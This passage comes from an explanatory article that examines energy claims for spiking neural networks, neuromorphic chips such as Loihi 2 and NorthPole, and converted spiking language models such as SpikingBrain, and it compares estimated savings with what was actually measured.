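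Yan, Bai and colleagues tested how much the 5.7 per cent break-even rate depends on their assumptions by raising and lowering the energy assumed for each operation by half. Varying the energy for moving activations gave break-even rates from 3.4 to 10.8 per cent, while varying the energy for fetching weights gave rates from 5.4 to 6.1 per cent. Varying the energy for additions or multiply-accumulates shifted the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, although the common estimate rests on the difference between these two operations. The exact break-even rate is therefore uncertain, but it clearly depends more on the energy used to move data than on the energy used for arithmetic.

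### Tests on image networks

The researchers also applied the model to trained networks. They measured how often the units of VGG16, an image network, were active on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, and used this activity to calculate the energy. A ratio below 1 means that the spiking network uses less energy than its twin.

| Time steps | Bits in twin | Spiking accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Spike rate, CIFAR-10 (%) | Energy ratio, CIFAR-10 | Energy ratio, CIFAR-100 |
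|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 82.1 | 5.5 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 3 | 90.7 | 6.4 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 3 | 91.8 | 7.1 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 3 | 92.9 | 7.7 | 1.82 | 1.95 |
| 7 | 3 | 93.1 | 8.2 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 4 | 92.9 | 8.5 | 1.97 | 1.96 |

The spiking network uses less energy than its twin in only one of the 12 cases, by about one per cent, and in that case both networks are much less accurate than they could be. With seven steps, accuracy rises from 82 to 93 per cent, but the spiking network then uses more than twice as much energy as its twin. The ratio falls again at eight steps only because the twin then needs four bits, since three cannot represent nine levels.

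Data movement explains nearly all of these results. An image network applies the same weights at many positions in the picture, so one fetch serves many uses and its energy barely affects the comparison. With three steps on CIFAR-10, each neuron sends 0.165 spikes per image on average, which takes 0.165 × 3.0 = 0.49 picojoules per hop. The twin's two bits take 0.50 picojoules, so the ratio is already 0.99.

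Transformers do worse in the model because their neurons fire more often, at rates of around 30 per cent. Above a rate of roughly 12 to 17 per cent, sending every one and zero as dense data uses less energy than sending spikes with addresses. The spiking network then sends *T* bits where its twin sends *b*, so it uses about 1.5 times as much energy with three steps and 3.75 times as much with 15. A calculation for a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 steps gave a ratio of 3.79.

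### If spikes were cheaper to send

These results depend heavily on the assumption that sending a spike takes twelve times as much energy as sending a bit of dense data. Yan, Bai and colleagues repeated the VGG16 calculation with other values. When a spike took no more energy than a dense bit, the spiking network used between 0.59 and 0.87 times the energy of its non-spiking counterpart in all 12 cases. When a spike took four times as much, the spiking network still used less energy in 11 cases, but at 64 times it used less in none.

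The factor of twelve is also one of the less certain numbers in the model. The 3.0 picojoules are an estimate that the developers of Loihi, Intel's 14-nanometre research chip, made before they had a finished chip to measure. The researchers measured the 0.25 picojoules themselves on a 22-nanometre circuit. Newer accelerators such as LoAS and SpikeX are designed to reduce the energy needed to move spikes, but moving a spike can't take less energy than moving the bit it replaces.

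The other way to improve the result is to send fewer spikes, and time-to-first-spike coding limits each neuron to one. With this coding, and with the same networks and original energy assumptions, the spiking version used less energy in five of six cases on CIFAR-10 and two of six on CIFAR-100. The best ratio was 0.66. All these figures leave out the energy used to control the chip. This omission may slightly favour the spiking network, since event-driven operation can require extra scheduling.

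### Other analyses

Three papers from 2023 had already cast doubt on the common estimate. In *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?*, Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues (2023) compared estimated energy savings with savings in simulated hardware for six published spiking methods on CIFAR-10. Operation counts gave savings by a factor of 10 to 83. The factor was 1.3 to 6.8 on a simulated digital chip and 2 to 25 on a simulated analog design, which computes inside its memory.

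The main problem on the digital chip was that the absence of a spike saved less energy than operation counts would suggest. The chip could skip an addition when no spike arrived, but it still fetched the data from memory, and it repeated these fetches at every step. The researchers avoided part of this waste with a design that read the weights once and kept them for all four steps, which cut the energy used to move data to and from memory by 62.5 per cent.

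The simulations still show savings because they keep the baseline from each original paper. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?*, point out that researchers usually compare spiking networks with ordinary networks that nobody has optimised for efficiency. They propose a measure called the bit budget, which multiplies the number of time steps by the bits per weight and the bits per spike. On programmable chips, the bit budget rose roughly in line with the energy used per connection. Four time steps of one-bit spikes have the same bit budget as a single pass with four-bit activations, but the single pass is more precise because it can represent 16 levels instead of five.

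Ottati and colleagues calculated the energy of one step in an image network in which each unit has 4,608 inputs. A spiking unit needs 13.1 nanojoules per time step if all its inputs fire. An ordinary unit with 8-bit numbers needs 24.1 nanojoules, but only once per image. If silence helps both networks equally, the spiking network therefore loses from the second step onwards. About nine tenths of its advantage in a single step comes from reading one-bit spikes instead of 8-bit activations, and only a tenth from avoiding multiplication. (The calculation uses 2.5 picojoules per byte of memory, twice what the paper's own figure for a 64-bit read implies, but correcting this hardly changes the ratio.)

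*All in one timestep* (2025) discusses a similar finding by Dampfhoffer and colleagues that, on digital chips, the benefit of spikes comes mainly from sparsity rather than from replacing multiplications with additions. This undermines the popular explanation of why spikes save energy, but networks that spike rarely enough can still save energy.

Spiking networks may be better suited to data that unfold over time than to still images. A spiking network has to process the same image several times, but a sound recording or the output of an event camera already consists of successive moments. Ottati and colleagues found that spiking and ordinary designs use comparable energy on tasks with this kind of data.

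In *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs*, Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026) reach a conclusion more favourable to spiking networks for time-series data. They divide each network's energy by a measure of its capacity, based on the largest number of regions it could split the space of possible inputs into. On this measure, ordinary and recurrent networks are more efficient than spiking ones only under specific conditions.

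That analysis favors the spiking network by assuming that the other networks can't skip zeros, that reading a single bit takes a twenty-fifth of the energy of reading a full number, and that addresses add no energy. The capacity measure is also an upper limit that real networks may not reach. In a small experiment by the same researchers, the actual number of regions grew considerably faster with width in the ordinary network than in the spiking one. The analysis shows that spiking networks can be more energy-efficient under plausible conditions, but not that they usually are.

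Papers now differ in what they count when they estimate energy use, so their figures are often not comparable. *SpikeQ* (2026) includes the energy used to read weights, send spikes and maintain each neuron's state. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) counts only multiply-accumulates and additions. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) calls a comparison on that basis "imprudent" and does not claim that its own low spike counts save energy compared with ordinary networks.

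### Matterhorn: silence for the most common value

The Matterhorn design starts from the finding that sending spikes takes a lot of energy. According to Yan, Tang and colleagues, additions account for less than three per cent of the energy used in existing spiking transformers, and moving data accounts for most of the rest. A spike uses 3.0 picojoules, three times as much as a dense four-bit activation, which uses 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. When weight fetches are included, a spiking network saves energy only if it produces fewer than about 0.35 spikes per neuron for each input.

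Even time-to-first-spike coding does not reach this level in its usual form. A four-bit activation can take 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The standard code represents the lowest value by silence and the others by a spike at a particular time. Only 0.19 per cent of these activations have the lowest value, so nearly every neuron fires. Zero is far more common, making up between 20 and 91 per cent of activations, depending on the place in the network.

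Matterhorn therefore represents zero with no spike and the lowest value with a spike at the last time step. The network computes exactly the same results with 31 per cent fewer spikes. A second version also rounds −1 and 1 to zero, so they need no spikes either. This changes the computation, so the researchers retrained the network to limit the damage. The energy figures below are for one layer of a small language model processing 64 texts of 128 tokens each.

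| Version | Spike rate per step | Energy (millijoules) | Relative to dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense four-bit network | – | 71.5 | 1.00 |
| Standard time-to-first-spike | 3.85% | 117.5 | 1.64 |
| Silence for zero | 2.52% | 77.2 | 1.08 |
| Silence for −1, 0 and 1 | 1.57% | 48.3 | 0.67 |

The spiking version that exactly preserves the results of the dense network it was converted from uses eight per cent more energy than that network. A version with fewer spikes uses a third less energy than the dense network, but its average score on seven language tests falls from 85.87 to 84.64. Both energy comparisons assume that each spike uses 3.0 picojoules, the figure for Loihi. If each spike used less than 2.77 picojoules, the exact version would use less energy than the dense network. At 0.25 picojoules, the version with fewer spikes would use a tenth as much energy as the dense network.

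In the comparison, the spiking network can lose some accuracy, but the dense network stays at four bits. A dense network with three-bit activations would move a quarter less data and, at the same energy per bit, would need roughly 56 millijoules. Matterhorn would still use less energy, but by about 14 per cent instead of 33. The paper does not test a three-bit dense network, so its accuracy is unknown.

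Matterhorn is good evidence that the choice of spike code can decide whether spikes save energy. With the same underlying network and 16 steps, the spiking version uses between 0.67 and 1.64 times as much energy as the dense version, depending on the code. But the researchers calculated these figures from the energy use of individual circuit parts and have not built a chip.

### The brain's 20 watts

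The human brain supports vision, speech and planning on about 20 watts, but this does not prove that spikes make it efficient, because the brain differs from a computer in many other ways. For example, it stores each connection's strength in the synapse itself, so it does not have to fetch weights from a separate memory. A digital chip that simulates spiking neurons usually has to fetch weights whenever a neuron spikes, and it may also have to update every neuron at every time step, including the silent ones.

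The 20 watts are also a poor measure of how much energy the brain uses for computation. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses only about 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5, or 35 times as much. Moving data also dominates energy use in the chip models. This supports designs that send little data and keep connections short, but not energy estimates that count only additions and multiplications.

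The comparison with ViT-G/14 also doesn't isolate the effect of spikes. It compares the power a brain uses while running with the energy a computer used for training, and the two systems do different tasks. Ottati and colleagues add that brains evolved under the constraints of biological materials, which electronic hardware doesn't share. A method that is efficient in nerve tissue may therefore be inefficient in silicon. Engineers can also copy one of the brain's main advantages, memory placed close to computation, without using spikes.

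## Neuromorphic chips and what has been measured on them

A *neuromorphic chip* keeps its memory beside its arithmetic units and does most of its work only when an event such as a spike arrives. Companies and universities have built such chips for more than a decade, but researchers rarely use them to check their energy claims for spiking networks. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models from 2023 to 2026. Thirteen used the common energy estimate based on 45-nanometre chips or a close variant, and none reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware.

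### How an event-driven chip works

The chip is a grid of small processors called cores. Each core holds a few hundred to a few thousand neurons and keeps the weights of their incoming connections in its own memory. When a neuron fires, its core sends a message to every core that contains one of the neuron's targets. The message passes through a network of routers, and over slower links if the target is on another chip. The receiving core looks up the matching weights and updates its neurons.

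A core that receives no messages has little to do, and in Scallan's interview *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester describes systems that put processors to sleep until spikes arrive. Some designs also have no chip-wide clock signal. The cores of Intel's Loihi 2 run independently within each time step but wait for one another at the end. Speck, a vision chip, has no shared time steps, so each spike moves on as soon as it is ready.

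On chips with time steps, the slowest part sets the pace. Leaving out optional extra processors, Oh and Lee calculate the length of a step as

$$t_{\text{step}} = \max(t_{\text{core}},\, t_{\text{network}}) + t_{\text{barrier}}$$

where the terms are the time needed by the busiest core, the time needed by the network, and the time the cores take to synchronise. One busy core can therefore hold up thousands of idle ones. Meanwhile every chip draws static power, which it uses whether or not its neurons fire. In published measurements on Loihi 2, static power made up 58 to 88 per cent of the total. Rare spikes reduce this part only if they shorten the step.

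Oh and Lee estimate that three published spiking transformers would use at least 10 to 26 times as much energy on Loihi 2 as their developers estimated, and 30 to 78 times as much under more typical assumptions. The main reason is that each spike requires fetching a weight, which takes about 26 times as much energy as the addition counted in the common estimate. The exact factors are uncertain. After Oh and Lee calibrated their simulator on a driving network, its predictions for an audio network's energy use were 11 to 22 times too low.

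### The main chips

| Chip or system | Size | Power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM, 2014) | 4,096 cores, 1 million neurons | About 0.07 W | Recognition in video and sensor data |
| Speck (SynSense) | About 328,000 neurons and an event camera on one chip | 0.42 mW at rest, from 0.7 mW in use | Always-on vision |
| Loihi 2 (Intel, 2021) | 120 cores, up to about 1 million neurons | Roughly 0.5–1 W per chip in the language-model test below | Research on event-driven networks |
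| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons | Up to 2,600 W | Research at large scale |
| SpiNNaker (Manchester, 2018) | 1,036,800 simple processor cores | About 100 kW | Brain simulation in real time |
| SpiNNaker 2 machine (Dresden, 2025) | About 35,000 chips, 5 million cores | – | Brain simulation and AI |

The power figures come from different workloads, so they give a rough sense of scale but can't be used to rank the chips by efficiency. SpiNNaker differs most from the others because its cores are ordinary low-power processors that simulate neurons in software.

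IBM's NorthPole, introduced in 2023, has memory beside its arithmetic units but uses no spikes. Its 256 cores keep all the weights on the chip and multiply ordinary numbers of two, four or eight bits on a fixed schedule. Running the image network ResNet-50, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule in IBM's measurements as NVIDIA's V100, a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. They produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token, with less than a millisecond between tokens in each text. These figures imply that the cards were serving up to 28 texts at once.

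NorthPole's results are good evidence that placing memory close to computation saves energy without spikes. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) groups neuromorphic chips with other language-model accelerators that keep memory on the chip. Skipping inactive units doesn't require spikes either. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier accelerators for ordinary image networks, such as Eyeriss v2 and SCNN, that skip zeros.

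### Sensing and control

Event-driven chips do best when a device must process one input at a time and little happens for long periods. In 2017, IBM researchers connected an event camera to a TrueNorth chip to recognise 11 hand gestures. The system was 96.5 per cent accurate and responded in about a tenth of a second, and the chip drew less than 0.2 watts. For a battery-powered sensor, idle power can matter more than speed, and Speck's processor uses less than half a milliwatt when idle. These absolute figures are useful, but they don't compare the chips with a conventional sensor chip designed for the same job.

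*All On-Board* (2026) compares Loihi 2 with a laptop processor on a control task, in which a small network learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. On Loihi 2, the simulated cart ran on the same chip as the network. Loihi 2 drew 600 times less power in training than the laptop processor and made each weight update 2.8 times as fast. By the paper's figures, its training runs succeeded about 70 per cent as often. After allowing for that, the paper puts the gain in energy efficiency at more than 1,000-fold.

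That ratio evidently leaves out Loihi 2's conventional x86 processor cores, which drew 1.56 watts in the test. A laptop drawing 600 times as much as those cores alone would need over 900 watts, far more than any laptop can supply. Other results also depend on what is counted. Oh and Lee found two published reports of the same Loihi measurement that differ sevenfold because only one includes the x86 cores.

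Neuromorphic chips are also well suited to simulating nerve cells. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares simulations of a worm's nervous system on Loihi 2 and on a Jetson, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and other devices. Loihi 2 was 514 times as fast on the smallest version of the network and 1,211 times as fast on the full version, where it also used about 2,200 times less energy. Its running time rose by less than six per cent between the two versions, while the Jetson's grew with the network. The Jetson ran NEURON, a general program for simulating nerve cells, so the two systems differed in software as well as hardware. The task also comes from neuroscience, and simulating a worm's few hundred neurons is very different from running a language model.

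### A language model on Loihi 2

The most informative test for language comes from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a model with 370 million weights that avoids matrix multiplication. Every weight in its large matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale, so the chip adds an input, subtracts it or skips it. In place of attention, the model updates a hidden state of fixed size:

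$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot c_t$$

Here *c* is new information from the current token, *f* determines how much of the old state to keep, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The model uses three features of neuromorphic design: local memory, a state that persists between steps, and the ability to skip zeros. Unlike the units of a classic spiking network, its units have no firing threshold and send 16-bit whole numbers, which Loihi 2 can carry in its messages.

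The researchers placed each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip and processed one text at a time. They compared the system with half-precision transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano and with models on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The figures below for writing text are for sequences of 500 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: mJ per token | Reading 500 tokens: mJ per token | Reading 16,000 tokens: mJ per token |
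|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-free 370M, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2 500M, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| Transformer 370M, H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Matrix-free 370M, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 had about three times the throughput of the Jetson and used half the energy per token. Abreu and colleagues called these results preliminary and expected further optimisation to improve them. They had not yet implemented the layers that convert between tokens and lists of numbers, which would require about seven more chips.

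Several differences besides the chip affect the comparison. The transformer on the Jetson, Qwen2, ran slowly partly because its 16-bit weights had not been quantised. It was also more capable, averaging 51.1 per cent on six language tests, compared with 39.6 for the matrix-free model and about 33 for random guessing.

The GPUs also ran far below their limits. The Jetson's memory can deliver at least 68 gigabytes a second, enough to read Qwen2's weights about 68 times, but the Jetson generated only 13 to 15 tokens a second. The gap was far wider on the H100, whose memory could deliver the weights of the 370-million-parameter transformer more than 2,000 times a second. A better-optimised baseline might therefore remove Loihi 2's speed lead. The test still showed that a complete stack of language-model blocks can run on neuromorphic chips at a useful speed.

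### Where the larger figures come from

Later papers cite bigger gains from the same experiments. The table shows where four sets of figures for text generation came from. Energy savings are relative to Qwen2 on the Jetson.

| Basis | Tokens per second | mJ per token | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one block on one chip | 71.3 | 59 | 13-fold |
| The same estimate with a 20 per cent slowdown | 59.4 | 70.8 | 11-fold |
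| Measurement on 24 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 2-fold |
| Projection for a model with more zeros | 224.1 | 75.0 | 11-fold |

The one-chip estimate assumed that a single chip would be active at any moment while the other 23 drew only static power, for a total of about 4.2 watts. The measured figures for the full system imply about 17 watts, and each token took 1.7 times as long as estimated, so the energy per token was nearly seven times the estimate.

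*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original model. A later revision, which includes hardware results from January 2025, claims four times the throughput of edge GPUs with a tenth of the energy. This claim is based on the one-chip estimate with an allowance for communication between chips, not on the 405 millijoules that Abreu and colleagues measured on the full system, although the two papers share several authors.

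Richter and colleagues go further, projecting up to 37 times the throughput and 16 times less energy. They trained the model to set more of its activations to zero and multiplied the measured speed of the original model by

$$\frac{1}{0.8 + 0.2\rho} \times \frac{1}{r}$$

where ρ is the share of non-zero activations sent between chips and *r* the share of multiply-accumulates that remain. For writing, ρ = 0.67 and *r* = 0.20, which gives a factor of 5.4. They reduced the energy by the same factor and did not run the new model on Loihi 2. The formula assumes that computing time falls exactly in line with the number of operations, but the time cores spend synchronising doesn't shrink in this way.

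The figures of 37 and 16 also apply only to reading a 500-token prompt, which is too short to use the Jetson well. For 8,000 tokens, the same projection gives about six times the throughput and a quarter of the energy. Richter and colleagues refer to the only "billion-parameter" model on neuromorphic hardware, but the version that ran on the chips had 370 million weights. The best measured result for generating text is therefore still three times the speed at half the energy.

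### The headlines of 2026

In July 2026, news reports described a Peking University chip as up to 478 times faster than NVIDIA's A100. The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain, for uses such as guiding surgeons (Chik, 2026, *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*). The underlying paper, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), describes hardware for networks that calculate how a shape changes over time. The chip stores values as the electrical conductance of tiny components and computes in the same place. This conductance drifts, which is usually a defect, but the researchers control the drift to set the length of each time step.

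The researchers combined hardware measurements with simulations to calculate the speed-up, which ranged from 50 to 478 times. In a separate comparison with earlier hardware for the same kind of network, the speed-up was 4 to 36 times and power fell by a factor of 12 to 25. These are substantial gains on a specialised problem, but the experiments did not involve language or general reasoning. The title of Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes a broader claim.

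The same month, Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026) announced a device that needed roughly 10,000 times fewer computer operations than conventional AI and detected abnormal heart rhythms with over 98 per cent accuracy, within a fifth of a heartbeat. *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection* (Dravid, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) reports the reduction in operations, which is not the same as a reduction in energy. The tests on heart recordings were simulated, according to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* (2026).

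In November, Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) described a chip claimed to recognise emotions from electrical signals recorded on the scalp, with a response time of 18 microseconds and a fortieth of the energy use of standard neural networks. Like heart monitoring, this is a small sensing task on a continuous signal, the kind of work for which event-driven designs have the clearest case.

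### Large batches, large models and training

Data centres serve many users at once, which favours GPUs because they can fetch each weight once and use it for a whole batch of requests. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) attributes the energy a GPU uses per token to the bytes it reads and the time it takes. A batch spreads much of both over many tokens. Loihi 2 already keeps its weights in local memory, so it gains much less from batching.

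Reading a long prompt has a similar effect to a large batch, because the GPU can apply each weight to many tokens at once. On the same matrix-free model, the H100 used about 25 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2 when writing one text, but about a quarter as much when reading a prompt of 16,000 tokens. As the prompt grew, the H100's energy per token fell from 6.1 to 0.9 millijoules, while Loihi 2's stayed at 3.7.

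Loihi 2 could also benefit from serving several users at once. When it generates a single text, only one of the 24 chips works at a time. With several texts, each chip could process a different one, just as the chips process different tokens of a prompt simultaneously. The energy used for generation might then fall towards 3.7 millijoules per token, but the measurements give no reason to expect Loihi 2 to beat a fully used GPU.

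Capacity is another obstacle. The 370-million-weight model needs about 31 chips for all its layers. At that ratio, the 1,152 chips of Hala Point would hold about 14 billion weights, and a model with a trillion weights would need roughly 84,000 chips. Local memory saves energy but takes up much more chip area per weight than the separate memory beside a GPU.

No neuromorphic chip is known to have trained a large language model. Zhu and colleagues developed their matrix-free model on GPUs and tested its training efficiency on an A100. Training requires small, precise changes to the weights, whereas Loihi 2 normally stores weights in eight bits. The pole-balancing network learned on the chip, but its task involves only four input numbers and two possible actions.

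## Language models built with spiking activations

Between 2023 and 2025, the largest spiking language models grew from 216 million weights to 76 billion, mainly because developers began converting trained transformers instead of training spiking models from scratch. A converted model gets most of its ability from the original transformer, so its scores mean little unless they are compared with the original's.

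### From SpikeGPT to SpikingBrain

SpikeGPT, the 216-million-weight model from 2023, was trained from scratch. It uses binary spikes and replaces full attention with a form of linear attention, a recurrent module with a fixed-size memory. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *BiSpikCLM* that it still depends on dense floating-point arithmetic.

SpikeGPT reached a perplexity of 39.8 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 40 is equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* gives 37.4 for the smallest version of GPT-2, an ordinary transformer from 2019 with about half as many weights as SpikeGPT. Guo and colleagues found that SpikeGPT averaged 34.3 per cent on eight multiple-choice tests of common sense and knowledge. Random guessing would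 give about 34 per cent, since some tests offer two options and others four.

In 2024, SpikeLLM converted existing transformers with 7 to 70 billion weights into spiking models. The converted models keep much of the originals' ability because they send whole numbers instead of binary spikes, but this also means they still need ordinary matrix multiplication.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, combined conversion with a change of attention. They made two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In the 7-billion-weight version, half the layers use linear attention and the other half attend only to the last 4,000 tokens. The 76-billion-weight version keeps full attention in four of its 28 layers. It also has a mixture of experts, which means that most layers contain many alternative feed-forward steps and use only a few for each token, so about 12 billion weights are active at a time.

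On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 7B model scored 65.8 per cent and its parent 74.2. The 76B model, which has about ten times as many weights as the parent, scored 73.6, while the parent scored 75.3 when tested the same way. These scores are for versions without spikes. Adding spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the average on seven tests by a further 1.2 points for the 7B model and 1.7 for the 76B model.

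### "Under 2 per cent of the data"

SpikingBrain 1.0 began with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Converting the model to the new architecture took roughly 150 billion more, less than 2 per cent of the 10 trillion or so that developers typically use to train such a model from scratch. SpikingBrain attracted attention partly because of this low percentage, but it covers only the data used to adapt a trained model and doesn't show that a spiking network learns language from less data.

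Converting an existing model into SpikingBrain2.0, released in April 2026, took 14 billion tokens of training before fine-tuning, less than a tenth as many as version 1.0 needed. Conversion therefore lets researchers test a new design with relatively little training, provided that a trained parent model is already available.

### How SpikingBrain2.0 converts Qwen3-4B

The parent, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers with full attention. To decide which layers to change, Pan and colleagues replaced the attention in one layer at a time and tested each of the 36 resulting models without retraining. Replacing the attention in an early layer usually hurt performance more than replacing it in a late one, probably because every later layer builds on the early layer's output.

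They then gave the nine most sensitive layers sparse attention, which divides the earlier text into blocks, picks the few that best match the current token, and applies ordinary attention only within them. Another 26 layers received linear attention plus ordinary attention over the last 128 tokens. The final layer kept full attention. After the same short training, this arrangement scored 60.3 per cent on MMLU, compared with 55.2 per cent for one that spaced the sparse layers evenly.

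The converted model keeps most of its parent's weights, but they no longer fit the operations around them. Immediately after the replacement, its loss was above 10, so it could barely predict text. It was therefore distilled from the original Qwen3-4B on 3 billion tokens of high-quality text, learning to match the teacher's next-token probabilities and attention outputs in each layer. This brought its MMLU score back to 69.9 per cent, compared with 72.5 for the teacher. Half as many tokens would have been enough to recover 94 per cent of the teacher's score.

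During training, the researchers randomly switched off the 128-token window half the time. Otherwise the model might have relied on the familiar window attention and left the linear attention poorly trained. When they tested the model without the window in the layers that use linear attention, it kept most of its ability.

Distillation used texts of 8,000 tokens and didn't restore the parent model's ability to handle long texts. Three further stages raised the text length to 64,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, using 11 billion tokens in total. The model was then fine-tuned on 500,000 examples of instructions, followed by 500,000 examples with written reasoning. In a final experiment, the model wrote its own answers to mathematics problems while a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B served as the teacher.

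The model produces spikes only when it runs. The program divides the activations entering each large matrix into groups of 128 and rounds them to 8-bit integers. It then writes the absolute value of each integer as seven binary digits, one per time step, and sends a spike for every digit that is 1. Each spike has the same sign as the integer.

Suppose one unit in a group stands for 0.1, and an activation is 0.52. It rounds to 5 units, which is 0000101 in binary, so the neuron sends one spike in the step worth 1 and another in the step worth 4. The receiving circuit takes the connection's weight for each spike, multiplies the one from the step worth 4 by 4 by shifting its binary digits, and adds the two to get five times the weight. An activation of −0.52 produces negative spikes in the same two steps.

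The result is the same as multiplying the weight by 5, so the spiking model is exactly as accurate as a quantised network with the same rounding. It uses none of the features that distinguish a biological neuron, such as a leak or a potential that builds up from one token to the next. It processes numbers one digit at a time, which engineers call bit-serial arithmetic.

### Which part produces which gain

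In its best-known result, SpikingBrain2.0 produces its first token ten times as fast as Qwen3-4B after a prompt of 4 million tokens. On 32 H100 GPUs, it took 46 seconds, compared with about 470 for Qwen3-4B. This test used ordinary 16-bit activations without spikes, so the whole gain comes from the new attention. The speedup falls to 1.8 times for a prompt of 250,000 tokens.

The advantage is smaller when the model generates text. In a separate test on eight A100 GPUs, SpikingBrain2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds per token after a prompt of 128,000 tokens, while its parent took 6.3. The converted model became faster than its parent only at a prompt length between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. On texts of ordinary length, its extra operations take more time than the new attention saves.

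In the version 1.0 paper, Pan and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes more directly by converting a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with each change alone and with both together. The new attention accounted for all of the speedup and most of the loss in accuracy. On its own, it cut the time to the first token for a 128,000-token prompt from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, but lowered the MMLU score from 61.8 to 56.1. Spikes alone lowered the score only to 61.2 and left the time unchanged, because a GPU runs them as ordinary whole numbers.

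The same holds for accuracy in version 2.0. The 0.69 per cent loss attributed to spikes is relative to the converted model at full precision. Rounding lowered that model's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 63.5 per cent. The parent scored 65.9 per cent, so the change of attention had already lowered the average about four times as much as the rounding did.

The spikes might save energy. Pan and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the positions in the spike trains were empty. With seven steps, this leaves about 2.5 spikes per activation, which is high for a chip that sends each spike separately with an address. The Matterhorn paper puts the break-even point at about 0.35 spikes per neuron against a four-bit network, and on its figures the point would be roughly twice as high against an eight-bit one.

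The circuit designed for SpikingBrain2.0 avoids this problem because it doesn't send spikes across a chip. It multiplies matrices by reading the binary digits in sequence and adding up the corresponding weights. In a simulation of its logic gates with real data from the model, it drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a unit that multiplies 8-bit numbers. It also needed 71 per cent less area, since adders are much smaller than multipliers.

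These figures measure power, which is energy per second, not energy per token. The spiking circuit takes in seven digits one after another, and if it needs more than about 1.9 times as long as the ordinary circuit to multiply the same matrices, it uses more energy despite drawing less power. The simulation also covers only the multiplication unit and its local buffers, not the main memory that holds the weights. The result is a promising sign that the circuit can be small, but the 47 per cent figure is weaker evidence of an energy saving than it appears.

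### The 40-fold estimate for version 1.0

The saving claimed for version 1.0 was far larger, at 43 times less energy than 16-bit arithmetic, based on a count of operations. On average, each activation produced 1.13 spikes, and each spike triggered an 8-bit addition that uses 0.03 picojoules, for a total of 0.034 picojoules per activation. A 16-bit multiply-accumulate uses 1.5 picojoules. An 8-bit one uses 0.23, which is only 6.8 times the spiking total. The rest of the 43-fold saving comes from using 8-bit numbers, which any quantised network can do.

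The spiking network saves much less energy once fetching the weights is counted. At 1.25 picojoules per byte, the 45-nanometre figure for a small on-chip memory, reading an 8-bit weight takes about 37 times as much energy as the additions. In Pan and colleagues' measurements, 18.4 per cent of activations produced no spike, so an ideal chip could skip fetching the weights for them. Even then, if each fetched weight serves only one token, the total would be about 1.05 picojoules for the spiking network and 1.48 for an 8-bit network. The saving falls from 6.8-fold to 1.4-fold against an 8-bit network, and from 43-fold to just under 4-fold against a 16-bit one.

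The paper describes the estimate as idealised. Memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch the weights for a silent neuron along with those for its active neighbours. The control circuits that detect and route spikes also use energy that the estimate leaves out.

The same kind of count would give version 2.0 a saving of only about 3-fold against 8 bits, because that model sends more spikes. The simulated circuit reduced power by a factor of 1.9, a smaller saving than the count gives, even before considering speed and main memory.

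### Other converted models

Members of the SpikingBrain team have also converted models without replacing their attention. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called SDLLM and applied it to LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. With spikes and 4-bit weights, the converted model averaged 66.4 per cent on six tests, compared with 70.4 for the original and 60.7 for SpikeLLM.

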